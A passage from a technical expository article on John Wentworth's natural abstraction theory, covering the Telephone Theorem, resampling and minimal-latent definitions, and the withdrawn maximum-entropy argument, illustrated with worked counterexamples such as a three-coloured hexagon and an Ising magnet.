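| 10 | 1,024 | 3.16 | 0.9995 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.47 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The number of bits that survive depends on what the observer knew beforehand. If the original length had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the first layer contains 3.83 bits about it, and this falls toward 3.33 bits as layers are added. If the person cut only one new string at each step, the errors would accumulate without averaging out, leaving half a bit after 100 copies and 0.007 bits after 10,000.

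Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works like this, by averaging many independent errors. The halving bit is a counterexample, since a single bit carries the information with no averaging. But the example is artificial because it gives no reason for the steps to become more reliable. In the string example, they become more reliable because the number of copies grows, so the conjecture may still be right for most physical systems.

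### Applying the theorem to the gas

For a box of gas, Wentworth treats snapshots of all the molecules at successive times as the blankets. He concludes that only energy, the number of molecules and volume carry information far into the future, though the theorem alone doesn't establish this.

Under exact classical mechanics, each snapshot determines all the earlier ones, so no information about M₀ is lost. The theorem still holds, with an fₙ that runs the laws of motion backward to recover the starting state, but it then gives no reason to prefer the energy to any other description of the gas. Wentworth avoids this by adding noise from quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies, so the chain can lose information. Even then, the theorem implies only that some posterior converges. Energy, particle number and volume determine this posterior because of how the gas behaves, and showing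 this requires the kind of mixing argument that physicists have found hard to prove.

Snapshots that record only a few digits of each position and velocity can't replace noise, because they are not blankets. The unrecorded digits also affect the future, so the snapshots need not form a Markov chain. The ten-bit window on the ring of 1,000 bits isn't a blanket either, which is why lost information could return to it.

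### How much of the theorem is a tautology?

In a comment on the original post, Leon Lang, who later co-wrote the 2023 review, called the mathematics "pretty tautological". He split the theorem into two claims. The first, which is true by definition, is that predicting M₀ from Mₙ requires only the posterior P(M₀ | Mₙ). The second is that this posterior eventually stabilizes, because a chain cannot keep losing information at the same rate forever. Lang added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that he had not found the proof trivial.

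The second claim has some content, but it is a special case of Lévy's theorem. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace the posterior with a measurable quantity, such as a temperature or the length of a message, and didn't know how to find such quantities in general. The theorem guarantees only a probability distribution over the states of M₀, which may have no simple interpretation, though calling this posterior fₙ may lead readers to imagine something like a temperature.

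Lang also noticed a mismatch between the theorem and the idea of abstraction. An abstraction summarises something nearby, such as a gear, to predict things far away, whereas in the theorem fₙ summarises the distant blanket Mₙ to predict M₀.

Another approach is to summarize M₀ by merging any states that lead to the same forecast for Mₙ. States that give the same forecast for one blanket also do so for every later one, so the summary can only stay the same or get coarser with distance. But requiring exactly equal forecasts is too strict. In the chain that flips with probability 1 per cent, a bit that starts as 1 is 1 after 100 steps with probability 0.566, and a bit that starts as 0 is 1 with probability 0.434. These forecasts get closer but never become equal, so an exact summary would have to keep the whole bit at any finite distance, even when it has almost no effect on the forecast. A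 useful definition has to tolerate small errors, but the theorem doesn't specify how large they may be.

### Finding constraints in practice

Wentworth was excited about the theorem mainly because it might make computation easier. Directly calculating what one part of a system implies about a distant part requires summing over all the noise in between, which is generally intractable for large systems. Finding functions that satisfy f(X) = g(Y) means solving equations, which he considered much easier. These functions would also be a compact way to store an abstraction. Physicists had used conserved quantities to forecast far ahead in time, but the theorem applies to distance in any direction.

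The examples show why it is hard to write a program that finds these constraints. A noisy system often has no exact constraints, so the program would have to look for approximate ones. But the bit in the 1 per cent chain satisfies Mₙ = Mₙ₊₁ 99 per cent of the time and still carries no information over a long distance. Whether an approximate constraint matters depends on how its errors accumulate over many steps. The theorem does supply a function, the posterior, but it is intractable to compute.

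Another difficulty is that the features depend on the choice of blankets. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* lists this among the major open questions, and it was one reason Wentworth next tried a definition based on resampling.

### Is the summary small?

The theorem does not limit the number of dimensions in the summary. If each player passes on a million random bits without error, all million survive, and the theorem holds trivially with an fₙ that discards nothing.

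Large amounts of information can survive in the ordinary world too. In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that opened his project of the same name, Wentworth used the example of tree DNA. When there are many related trees, a typical sequence helps predict distant ones, so it can be a natural abstraction, whereas if only one tree were left in the universe, most of its sequence would be useless for predicting anything far away. He pointed out that this summary is too large for a human brain, though people can still refer to it and reason about it without knowing the sequence.

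Wentworth nevertheless came to treat the theorem as support for the claim that low-dimensional summaries exist. *Natural Abstractions* quotes an early comment in which he called this claim "basically proven", provided that the proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical. In the same comment he acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Lang, Chan and Jenner replied that dimension was the whole point of the claim. They agreed that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries, but thought the evidence came from examples and intuition.

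In his 2023 response to the review, Wentworth conceded the point, writing that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume for a while that deterministic constraints would in practice be low-dimensional. In hindsight he considered this "arguably not true in general at all". The theorem therefore does not establish that summaries are small, which remains an empirical claim about our universe.

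### Finite distances and Soares's review

An infinite limit also misses most abstractions. Lang, Chan and Jenner point out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no predictable difference in another galaxy, and will make none anywhere by the end of the universe. They suggest looking for plateaus, which are ranges of distance where the information hardly falls.

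For example, suppose that the conserved bit in the earlier two-bit chain instead flips with probability one in a million at each step. The total information still falls to almost exactly 1 bit within 20 steps, but it is still 0.99 bits after 1,000 steps. After a million steps it is 0.013 bits, and in the limit it is zero. The summary that the theorem gives in the limit is therefore empty, even though this bit is the one to track for any forecast between 20 and 1,000 steps ahead. Nearly conserved quantities like this come up again in the 2023 argument about symmetries.

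Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, focused on finite distances in his 2023 review of Wentworth's work. He shared the underlying hope, which he explained using the example of a gas. To predict one molecule's velocity after a long time, a forecaster can either simulate everything from almost perfect knowledge or use the distribution set by the average energy. Without that knowledge, being much cleverer doesn't improve the prediction. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be unavoidable in a similar but weaker sense, so that even a very capable AI system would need them.

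He did not think Wentworth's mathematics had achieved this. Physicists can already identify energy in well-behaved cases, so he wanted a way to relax the requirement of perfect conservation. He looked most closely at a related theorem about mutual information, which requires infinitely many variables. He also found an example in which the information in the infinite system was not the limit of the information in its finite approximations. He argued that we can't learn anything about windows from such a theorem, because there are only finitely many of them. He extended the criticism to the Telephone Theorem, and complained that Wentworth claimed more in his English descriptions than he had proved.

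For the Markov chain version, this is slightly overstated, because the same argument does give a finite result. If the first blanket carries H bits of information about M₀, then fewer than H/ε of the later steps can lose more than ε bits each. With H = 10 bits and 1,000 steps, at least one step must lose no more than 0.01 bits, so by Pinsker's inequality the posteriors before and after it differ on average by at most 0.059 in total variation distance. This result is weak because it doesn't identify which step that is, and the loss there may be small only because no information about M₀ remains.

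A newer version of the theorem, which Wentworth described to Lang, Chan and Jenner, does not use a Markov chain but has the same weakness. Start with n variables that together contain information about a target Y, and repeatedly remove the variable whose removal loses the most information. The total information lost cannot exceed the entropy of Y. If Y has 10 bits and there are 1,000 variables, then at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables must lose at most 0.01 bits. The variables left at that stage are approximately redundant, and the hope is that interesting abstractions are found there. But suppose ten of the variables contain one bit of Y each and the other 990 contain nothing. The procedure removes those ten first, and the variables that remain contain no information about Y.

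Soares's practical complaint still holds, because neither finite result identifies anything like a window. He still thought Wentworth's intuitions were good and that someone might repair the theorems. He guessed that a notion loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design and goals would strongly affect which ones it used.

Wentworth replied that his discussions with Soares took place when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak. He agreed that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. In May 2023 he wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction for about a year and a half, and asked whether the new theorem might be a better foundation.

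## 2022: abstractions as information that survives resampling

The summaries in the Telephone Theorem depend on the chosen sequence of blankets, as in the house with two antennas. Finding everything that matters about the house would require going through every possible sequence. In 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that needs no blankets. He had noticed that information can pass through many blankets only if each contains it, so he based the definition on this repetition instead of on distance.

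Information is redundant if it can be recovered from many different places. A gear's rotation speed is redundant because any small patch of the gear gives a good estimate of it. Redundancy need not involve distance. Someone who cuts open one pencil and finds graphite inside wood can expect the same of pencils anywhere. As *Natural Abstractions* explains, a definition based on redundancy needs only a list of parts and their joint distribution.

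### Redrawing one part at a time

Wentworth tests for redundancy by throwing away one part and seeing what the others can restore:

1. Draw all the parts X₁, …, Xₙ from their joint distribution P. Call this starting state X⁰.
2. Pick one part at random and discard its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from P[Xᵢ | all the other parts].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 indefinitely, and ask what the final state X^∞ still says about X⁰.

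The redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞). The function F(X⁰) = P(X^∞ | X⁰), the probability distribution of the final state given the initial state, contains exactly this information.

Suppose the parts are the genomes of many people. Someone discards one genome and resamples it based on the rest. At most positions the other genomes are all identical, so the new genome matches them. Where 10 per cent of the others have a mutation, the new genome has it with a probability of about 10 per cent. Resampling loses the individual's mix of variants but keeps the sequence that everyone shares.

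Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and physicists call a version of it Glauber dynamics. They mostly use it to produce samples from P, so they want the influence of the starting state to disappear quickly. Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting state that remains after many resampling steps.

For example, let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a written record of the result. If the record is always right, redrawing either one from the other gives the same value as before, so 1 bit survives any number of redraws. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a 10 per cent chance of a mismatch. After eleven alternating redraws, the pair contains only 0.008 bits of information about its starting state.

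In a system with finitely many states, the only information that survives resampling is which cluster the system is in. Two possible states are linked if they differ in only one part, and each connected group of states is a cluster. A redraw can reach any linked state but can never leave the cluster, so the clusters are the system's closed groups. A redraw can also return the old value, which rules out fixed cycles, and a finite chain without fixed cycles preserves only which closed group it is in.

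Information theorists have studied the two-variable version of this quantity since the 1970s as the Gács-Körner common information. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) describes it as the entropy of a component label in a graph linking values of X and Y that can occur together. It also notes that the measure is discontinuous. If the record of the coin is wrong one time in a million, the coin and the record still share 0.99998 bits of mutual information, but their common information drops from 1 bit to zero.

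### How the Telephone summaries fit in

In a sequence of nested blankets B₁, B₂, … that do not overlap, neighbouring blankets may share a quantity exactly, so that fₙ(Bₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Bₙ₊₁). Redrawing one variable in Bₙ leaves Bₙ₊₁ unchanged. Since Bₙ₊₁ determines fₙ(Bₙ), the redraw must leave fₙ(Bₙ) unchanged too. Resampling therefore conserves the shared quantity, which makes it a function of F. This holds for every such sequence, so in the house example F contains both broadcasts.

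Most Telephone summaries become exact only in the limit. For these, one can use the tail events that determine them. Redrawing finitely many variables changes only finitely many blankets, so it cannot affect a tail event. For example, in the family of copied strings, redrawing one string does not change the limit of the layer averages.

That covers any finite number of redraws, but F describes the state after infinitely many. *Natural Abstractions* only sketches the argument for F, and its authors were not certain that anyone could turn the sketch into a proof.

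F can also contain much more than the Telephone summaries. If two trees share a detail that no other tree has, the detail survives resampling even though it appears in only two places. Listing every variable twice would make all information redundant. The review suggests fixing this by redrawing several variables at a time, so that only information with many copies survives.

### Minimal latents

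Wentworth reached the same quantity from another direction in 2022, by asking which concepts different observers would have in common. Suppose an observer explains the similarities among many trees by a latent variable Λ, meaning one that nobody observes directly, such as the general facts about trees. Given Λ, the individual trees are independent:

P[X | Λ] = ∏ P[Xᵢ | Λ].

Many variables meet this condition, including a complete record of every tree. Wentworth called Λ minimal if every other variable Λ′ that meets the condition contains all the information Λ has about the trees, so that Λ, Λ′ and X form a Markov chain. Observers who used different latent variables would then all have that information.

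The connection to resampling comes from a simple choice of Λ′. Let it be all the trees except one. Once these are known, only one tree remains uncertain, so the independence condition holds trivially. By minimality, the other trees must contain everything Λ says, and this is true whichever tree one leaves out:

P(Λ | X) = P(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ) for every i.

Resampling a single tree therefore cannot change what can be inferred about Λ from the collection, so a minimal latent can depend only on information that resampling conserves.

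A minimal latent often doesn't exist. For example, if the record of a coin flip is wrong one time in ten, the flip and the record each qualify as Λ′, so a minimal latent would have to be contained in both. Only a constant is contained in both, but the flip and the record are still dependent given a constant. In a finite system, a minimal latent exists exactly when the parts are independent given their cluster.

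Information theorists have an older version of this condition for two variables. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) compares the Gács-Körner quantity with mutual information and with Wyner's common information, which is the least information a variable must contain about a pair for its members to be independent given that variable. For the coin and the noisy record, the three values are 0, 0.53 and 0.87 bits. The three quantities are equal only if the pair is independent given its exactly shared part, which is also the condition for a minimal latent.

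Wentworth tried to fix this by relaxing the independence condition for infinite systems. Given Λ, any finite group of variables would have to be nearly independent of all but finitely many others. One can then leave out any finite group when choosing Λ′, so Λ can contain only information with very many copies. He expected minimal latents to exist much more widely under this condition, but did not have full proofs. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later used different conditions.

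### Which limit comes first

If a finite system gives every configuration a positive probability, all of its states are in one cluster. Resampling then converges to P from any starting state, and the redundant information is exactly zero. This would typically happen in a realistic model of a gear with finitely many atoms, because thermal noise makes almost any combination of velocities possible, even if very unlikely. Information can be conserved exactly only if the system is infinite or has hard constraints that make some configurations impossible.

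Wentworth knew this, and showed how the two limits compete using a stick of unknown length L. Someone measures it N times, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, and has no useful prior knowledge of L. In each round of resampling, one first redraws L given the measurements and then redraws the measurements given L. Each half of the round adds a random shift of about σ/√N, so after T rounds L has drifted by about

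σ√(2T/N).

The table gives this drift for σ = 1 millimetre.

| Measurements | Drift after 100 rounds (mm) | Drift after 1,000,000 rounds (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 14.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 1.41 |

Running more rounds (T) with a fixed number of measurements (N) eventually erases all information about the original length, while taking more measurements with a fixed number of rounds shrinks the drift to zero. If both grow in proportion, the drift settles at a value that depends on their ratio. "Resample forever in a very large system" is therefore ambiguous unless the order of the limits is specified.

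In a magnet, information can last far longer. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations* (Gheissari and Sinclair, 2021) uses a version in which the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the number of neighbouring pairs with opposite spins and β rises as the temperature falls. On a large square grid, the critical value of β is about 0.88. When β is above this value, and the temperature is therefore below critical, most spins point the same way (about 96 per cent at β = 1).

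Redrawing a spin requires knowing only its four neighbours. At β = 1, the new spin points up with probability 0.982 if all four point up and 0.881 if three do. Stray spins therefore tend to return to the majority direction.

To reverse its direction, the magnet must pass through states in which one large region points up and another points down. Each disagreeing pair along the boundary between them multiplies the state's probability by exp(−β). For N spins in d dimensions, Gheissari and Sinclair give the time resampling takes to erase the effect of the worst starting state as the exponential of a multiple of N^(1−1/d). On a square grid, this exponent is proportional to the side length, so doubling the side roughly squares the time. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) shows that if every spin interacts with every other, the exponent grows at least in proportion to N. Above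 the critical temperature, a constant multiple of N log N redraws is enough.

The other details disappear much sooner. Gheissari and Sinclair proved that a square grid whose spins all start up or all start down, with equal probability, reaches equilibrium after N^(1+o(1)) redraws, which grows only slightly faster than N. For a very long time afterward, essentially the only information left about the start is one bit, its direction. A broad strip of down spins in an otherwise upward magnet can also last a long time, probably exponentially long in three dimensions, but such a strip is very unlikely in a magnet at equilibrium.

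In an infinite magnet, the direction never reverses. Nobody can pick a spin uniformly from an infinite grid, so physicists instead resample each spin at its own random times. The magnet's size then goes to infinity before time does, and one bit, the direction, survives forever. If time goes to infinity first, every finite magnet loses its original direction, and no information survives at any size.

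Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties in the hope that a mathematician would sort them out later. A year later, *Natural Abstractions* noted that none had, and that it was still unclear in what sense the process converges to X^∞. In practice, Wentworth suggested looking for information that resampling loses slowly. This criterion fits both the stick and the magnet, but someone still has to choose what rate of loss counts as slow.

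### A theorem that fails on a hexagon

Wentworth also claimed that resampling preserves locality. His first theorem of 2022 states that if P is a product of factors over some graph, then the distribution of X^∞ given X⁰ is a product over the same graph. For a gear, this would mean that, given the rotation speed, the remaining vibrations of each patch still depend directly only on those of neighbouring patches, so one could study a patch in detail without tracking the whole gear.

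His proof sketch starts from the fact that, in the limit, another redraw does not change the distribution of X^∞ given X⁰. Because each redraw uses only a variable's neighbours, each variable must be independent of all the others given its neighbours. He then applies the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, which lets him write a distribution with these independence properties as a product of local factors.

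That theorem needs a further assumption. *Markov Random Fields, Markov Cocycles and The 3-colored Chessboard* (Chandgotia and Meyerovitch, 2013) identifies the key one as a "safe symbol", a value that any variable can take whatever values its neighbours have, and cites counterexamples by J. Moussouris showing that the conclusion can fail without it. But in a finite system with a safe symbol, the variables can be changed to that value one at a time, so every state is in the same cluster and resampling erases all information about the initial state. The assumption therefore holds only when there is no conserved information to condition on.

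*Natural Abstractions* reports that Wentworth said his proof sketch was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. The theorem is false for finite systems with hard constraints, as shown by the following small example, which is not from the literature. The six corners of a hexagon are each coloured red, green or blue so that neighbouring corners always differ, and all such colourings are equally likely. This distribution is a product over the edges, with a factor of 1 for an edge whose ends differ and 0 for one whose ends match.

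We can count the colourings by numbering the colours 0, 1 and 2 and walking around the hexagon. Each step changes the colour by +1 or −1, where going from 2 to 0 counts as +1. The walk returns to its starting colour, so the six steps add up to a multiple of 3. The sum is also even, because all six steps are odd, so it can only be −6, 0 or 6.

| Sum of steps | Colourings | What resampling can do |
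|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Reach all 60 |
| 6 | 3 | Change nothing |
| −6 | 3 | Change nothing |

A corner can change colour only if its two neighbours match. The steps on either side of it are then +1 and −1, in some order, and recolouring the corner swaps them, so the sum stays the same. Repeated recolouring can turn any of the 60 colourings with sum 0 into any other. The other six run red, green, blue, red, green, blue in one direction or the other, so no corner has matching neighbours. *Frozen (Δ+1)-colourings of bounded degree graphs* (2018) calls such colourings frozen and notes that they are fixed points of Glauber dynamics.

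The hexagon therefore has seven clusters. One contains 60 colourings, and the other six contain one each. Knowing the cluster gives 0.67 bits of information. If the process starts at one of the 60 colourings, it ends up equally likely to be at any of them.

Now we fix the opposite corners 1 and 4 to be red. Corners 2 and 3 lie between them on one side, and corners 5 and 6 on the other.

| Corners 2 and 3 | Corners 5 and 6 | Sum of steps |
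|---|---|---|
| Green, blue | Blue, green | 0 |
| Green, blue | Green, blue | 6 (frozen) |
| Blue, green | Green, blue | 0 |
| Blue, green | Blue, green | −6 (frozen) |

In the original distribution all four rows are equally likely, so the two sides are independent. Any product over the hexagon's edges must have this independence, because corners 1 and 4 separate the two sides. But if the process started among the 60, only the two rows with sum 0 are possible, so each side determines the other and they share one bit of information. The limiting distribution is therefore not a product over the hexagon, and the theorem fails.

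The first step of Wentworth's sketch still holds here. A corner's colour is forced if its neighbours differ, and is equally likely to be either of the other two colours if they match, whatever the rest of the hexagon looks like. So each corner depends only on its neighbours, but this no longer guarantees that groups of corners are independent.

Opposite corners match in only 6 of the 60 colourings, so the average dependence between the sides is 0.1 bits, but it grows on larger rings. When the steps around a 600-corner ring sum to 0, the steps on one half must cancel those on the other. Among these colourings, the halves share about 3 bits of information given the colours of two opposite corners, and each doubling of the ring adds about half a bit.

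The conserved sum is local, since each term involves only two neighbouring corners. Weighting each colouring by exp(λ × sum) would still give a product over the edges, and the two sides would stay independent. The dependence comes from fixing the total exactly, as in the microcanonical distribution.

Hard constraints and conserved quantities do not always cause this failure. According to *Reconfiguration of List Colourings* (2025), a ring of five corners has 30 three-colourings, none of them frozen, which form two clusters of 15. Within each cluster, the two sides between any pair of non-neighbouring corners remain independent. The infinite magnet also avoids the failure, because its upward and downward phases follow the same local rules for redrawing a spin.

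The failure also breaks the proof of Wentworth's second theorem of 2022, which begins from the first theorem. The second theorem states that variables far apart in the graph are independent given F. It also doesn't follow from F containing the Telephone summaries. A Telephone summary makes the two ends of its own sequence of blankets independent, but F usually contains more, and the hexagon shows that conditioning on extra information can create dependence. Wentworth had also hoped to apply gKPD to the resampled variables, which would require them to form a sparse network.

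## 2022 to 2023: the argument for maximum-entropy form and its withdrawal

That hope was part of a larger claim Wentworth made in May 2022 in *Maxent and Abstractions*, a technical post on how the details of a system are distributed for someone who knows only its natural abstractions. He claimed that in most real-world cases this distribution has maximum entropy, like that of the states of a gas at a given temperature. He had two partial arguments for this but no general one that satisfied him.

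### The claim

Let X be the low-level variables, which form a Bayes net, and let H be the high-level variables that summarise them. The claim is that

P[X | H] = (1/Z) P[X] exp(λ(H)·Σfᵢ(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ)).

Jaynes's calculation shows that this distribution has the largest entropy relative to P[X] among all distributions with a given average of Σfᵢ. Wentworth also required that each feature be a sum of local terms, and that knowing the Lagrange multipliers λ be equivalent to knowing the high-level variables. In the gas, the multiplier is −β and the high-level variable is the temperature.

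For ten flips of a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads, H is θ and the feature is the number of heads k. The distribution of the flips given θ is 2^(−10) exp(λk)/Z with λ = log(θ/(1 − θ)), so θ = 0.8 gives λ ≈ 1.39.

The base distribution here is that of a fair coin. It can't be the overall distribution of the flips, which is what P[X] literally means. Averaging P[X | H] over H gives P[X], so the average of exp(λk)/Z over the possible biases would have to equal 1 for every k from 0 to 10. But an average of exponentials curves upward in k, so it can equal 1 for at most two values of k. The claim therefore makes sense for the coin only if P[X] means a fixed base distribution.

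The formula would greatly reduce the number of values needed to store an abstraction. *Natural Abstractions* explains the storage problem using Wentworth's example of a wooden chair, where the aim is to record how the state of one part depends on the state of another. Suppose a part has 100 small patches of wood with ten possible states each. A full table of their joint distribution has 10^100 entries, and each state of the distant part needs its own table. With the formula, if each patch has two parents, the local term for each patch needs only 1,000 entries. Three features and the base distribution together take about 400,000 numbers, and each new state of the distant part changes only three multipliers.

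Some calculations would stay hard. Z would still be a sum over 10^100 states, and sampling from an exponential family can take exponentially long, as it does for the cold magnet.

### The argument from mixing

Wentworth's first argument builds on the Telephone Theorem. Let M₁, M₂, … be successive blankets around X.

1. The posterior for X given an outer blanket is a weighted average of the posteriors given the blanket inside it: P[X | Mₙ₊₁] = Σ P[X | Mₙ] P[Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁].
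2. Mixing distributions in this way cannot lower entropy.
3. A step may conserve some quantities. Because it acts linearly on the distribution, these should be averages, E[f(X) | Mₙ].
4. The entropy of everything else should keep rising. The posterior should therefore approach the largest entropy that the conserved averages allow, which gives P[X | Mₙ] = (1/Z) P[X] exp(λ(Mₙ)·f(X)).

Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy. He pointed out that it has information travel along a single line of blankets, which gives no reason for f to be a sum of local terms. But he reported that the result was easy to check by computer for small systems, and that his own checks had agreed with it.

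Step 2 is true only on average. Suppose X is a fair bit. A messenger reports it correctly half the time and otherwise says "unknown". A second messenger repeats "1" but replaces both "0" and "unknown" with "not 1". Someone who hears "unknown" from the first messenger has 1 bit of uncertainty about X. Someone who then hears "not 1" from the second has only 0.92 bits, because the probability that X is 0 is now two thirds. Averaged over all messages, the uncertainty rises from 0.5 to 0.69 bits.

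The average relative entropy of the posterior from P[X] equals the mutual information I(X;Mₙ). With entropy measured relative to P[X], as in the claim, steps 1 and 2 therefore restate the data processing inequality, and anything new in the argument must come from step 4.

But step 4 doesn't follow. The Telephone Theorem shows that the posterior settles, and every average then settles with it, so every average counts as conserved. Any distribution has the largest entropy among those that match all of its averages, because no other distribution matches them all. The result is informative only if a short list of averages is enough, and the argument doesn't limit the length of the list.

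A simple chain shows that the list of features can be infinite. Let F be a random number, let X be F plus noise, and let every blanket contain F unchanged. The chain then perfectly conserves a single number, F. The distributions of X given F form an exponential family if the noise is normal, but not if it is Cauchy, because then no finite list of features works for every F. In an exponential family with k features, the log densities for different values of F differ only by linear combinations of k fixed functions and a constant. For Cauchy noise, the slope of the log density is −2(x − F)/(1 + (x − F)²), which becomes infinite at the complex numbers F ± i. Each F has its own pair of such points, so no finite set of functions can be combined to produce all the slopes.

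The chain also shows why a small hidden variable is different from the small summary of the data that gKPD requires. If 1,000 readings each equal F plus independent Cauchy noise, F is one number, but an exact posterior for F depends on all 1,000 readings.

The computer checks are weak evidence, because small systems fit the formula almost automatically. If the information that survives has only g possible values, X has only g limiting distributions. Any g distributions that are positive on the same states belong to one exponential family with g − 1 features, which are the logarithms of the other distributions' ratios to the first. For example, if one bit survives, a single feature is always enough. A serious test would need a conserved quantity with many values and a limit on the number of features.

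### The argument from resampling

Wentworth's other argument uses resampling to bring in local terms. It starts from a state X⁰ and resamples until only the conserved quantities F are left.

1. The final state X^∞ has the original distribution P, restricted to states with the same value of F as X⁰. All other states have probability zero.
2. Given X⁰, the distribution of X^∞ is still a product over the original Bayes net.
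3. If F has few dimensions, F(X^∞) is a small summary of everything X^∞ says about X⁰, so gKPD applies with X⁰ as the unknown.
4. gKPD gives an exponential form with local features, apart from a few exceptional variables. The base is the distribution for some reference starting state, and switching to P may add one feature.
5. If there are no exceptions, the result is the claimed formula.

The conservation law then becomes

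E[Σfᵢ(X^∞) | X⁰] = Σfᵢ(X⁰),

where the sums also run over the parents in each term. Wentworth wrote that this gave basically the result he wanted, for abstractions defined by resampling. He found the exceptions annoying, but his main worry was approximation. The resampling and Telephone definitions agree when conservation is perfect and the distance infinite. He did not know whether they still agree when both are approximate, and he had no efficient way to compute both in a large system and compare them.

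Line 2 is the graph-structure theorem, which fails for the three-coloured hexagon. Lines 1 and 3 also conflict. gKPD requires the data to have the same possible values whatever the unknown is, but line 1 gives zero probability to every state with a different value of F. So if F has more than one value, the theorem never applies to exact conservation. The conclusion can't be exactly right either, for the same reason that a microcanonical distribution is not canonical.

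For the gas, looking at a small part of the system can close the gap, but that doesn't always work. One counterexample is a row of 1,000 relays that all hold the same number F, each copying it exactly from the one before. Each relay also drives a meter that reads F plus independent Cauchy noise. The network is sparse because each relay links directly only to its neighbours and its own meter. Redrawing a relay gives F again, because its neighbours hold F, and redrawing a meter gives a new reading centred on F.

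Resampling therefore conserves F, which is a single number, and the distribution given F still factors over the network. But the readings given F are independent Cauchy variables, so even two or three of them have no short list of features that works for every F. In the gas, every molecule contributes to the total energy, and states with the same total are equally likely. The relays' F is not a total of the readings, so counting states with the same total does not give an exponential form.

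### The announced proof and its withdrawal

In December 2022, Wentworth's *The Plan − 2022 Update* announced "a satisfying proof of the maxent form for natural abstractions on Bayes nets". He planned to write it up as a paper that might interest complex systems researchers, and then to build the algorithms that the formula implied. He had earlier hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but he missed that target.

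By March 2023 Wentworth had withdrawn the proof. *Natural Abstractions* reports that he privately told its authors the proof was wrong, and traces the problem to the claim that the resampled variables keep the sparse structure of the original network. Wentworth also gave an 80 per cent chance that the maximum-entropy statement itself was wrong, and had no further evidence for it in the form he had stated.

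If the number of features is unlimited, the statement is trivially true of every positive distribution. As a theorem about all sparse networks with a small conserved summary, it is false, because the relays are a counterexample. But Wentworth's original claim was about most real-world cases, and a row of relays with Cauchy meters is not typical of those. That weaker claim is still open, and neither of his arguments does much to support it.

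### Why maximum-entropy distributions are common

In an AXRP interview from May 2022, Wentworth said it made sense for distributions to have maximum entropy, but found it strange that the constraints were always on averages. Many other kinds of constraint are imaginable. He thought the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem highlighted this puzzle without solving it.

He returned to maximum-entropy distributions in April 2023, a few weeks after the review appeared, in *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?* There he asks why these distributions describe measured frequencies, such as those of gas molecules' velocities, and not only what an observer should believe.

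One argument for maximum-entropy beliefs needs no physics. *Why maximize entropy?*, a mathematical note, describes a game in which a player names a distribution p, and an opponent then picks the true distribution from all those with the required average. If outcome x comes up, the player receives log(p(x)/μ(x)), where μ is the base distribution. The maximum-entropy p earns the same expected payment whatever the opponent picks. For Jaynes's die with an average of 4.5, that payment is 0.26 bits. Any other p would earn less if the true distribution were the maximum-entropy one. The game gives a player good reason to bet on the maximum-entropy distribution, but it doesn't explain why molecules would follow it.

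Wentworth's explanation for the molecules is that chaos erases everything an observer knows about them except the conserved quantities. If energy is the only conserved quantity, the entropy of the approximate state (the leading digits of each position and velocity) should rise to the maximum the energy allows. Observers with different starting beliefs would then end up with the same forecast, even if one knew much more at the start. Measured frequencies should follow the same distribution as long as the experiment doesn't arrange the unmeasured digits in a special pattern.

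The argument is informal, and the assumption that energy is the only constraint can fail for a very long time, as it did in the simulation by Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou.

### Fixed totals and fixed averages

An isolated gas has an exactly constant energy, whereas the Boltzmann (or canonical) distribution fixes only the average energy. Wentworth answers that this makes little difference in a large system. If distant regions of the gas are roughly independent, the random variations in their energies mostly cancel, so the total is almost always close to its average. For an ideal gas of N atoms, the total typically varies by a fraction √(2/(3N)) of its average. This is 26 per cent for ten atoms and about 3 parts in 10^12 for 10^23 atoms.

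A commenter on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* similarly asked why maximising entropy often gives good answers. Someone who knows the average of some past results can discard every sequence of results with a different average and use the ones that remain. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and it looks nothing like maximising entropy.

An example with dice gives a partial answer. Suppose we throw a fair die several times and learn that the results averaged exactly 4.5. The table gives the probability of each face on any one of those throws, given that average.

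| Face | Two throws (total 9) | Four throws (total 18) | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.347 |

The methods disagree badly with two throws but are already close with four, and the difference disappears as the number of throws grows. The other throws act as a reservoir for the one we look at, as the rest of the gas does for one molecule.

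When distant regions are not independent, fixing the average can give a very different result from fixing the total. Suppose the spins in a large, cold magnet can trade places but not flip, so that exactly 70 per cent always point up. At β = 1 the magnet separates into one large region where most spins point up and a smaller one where most point down. If instead only the average share is fixed at 70 per cent, the maximum-entropy distribution gives a probability of about 0.72 that 96 per cent of all the spins point up and 0.28 that 96 per cent point down, so a share close to 70 per cent is extremely unlikely.

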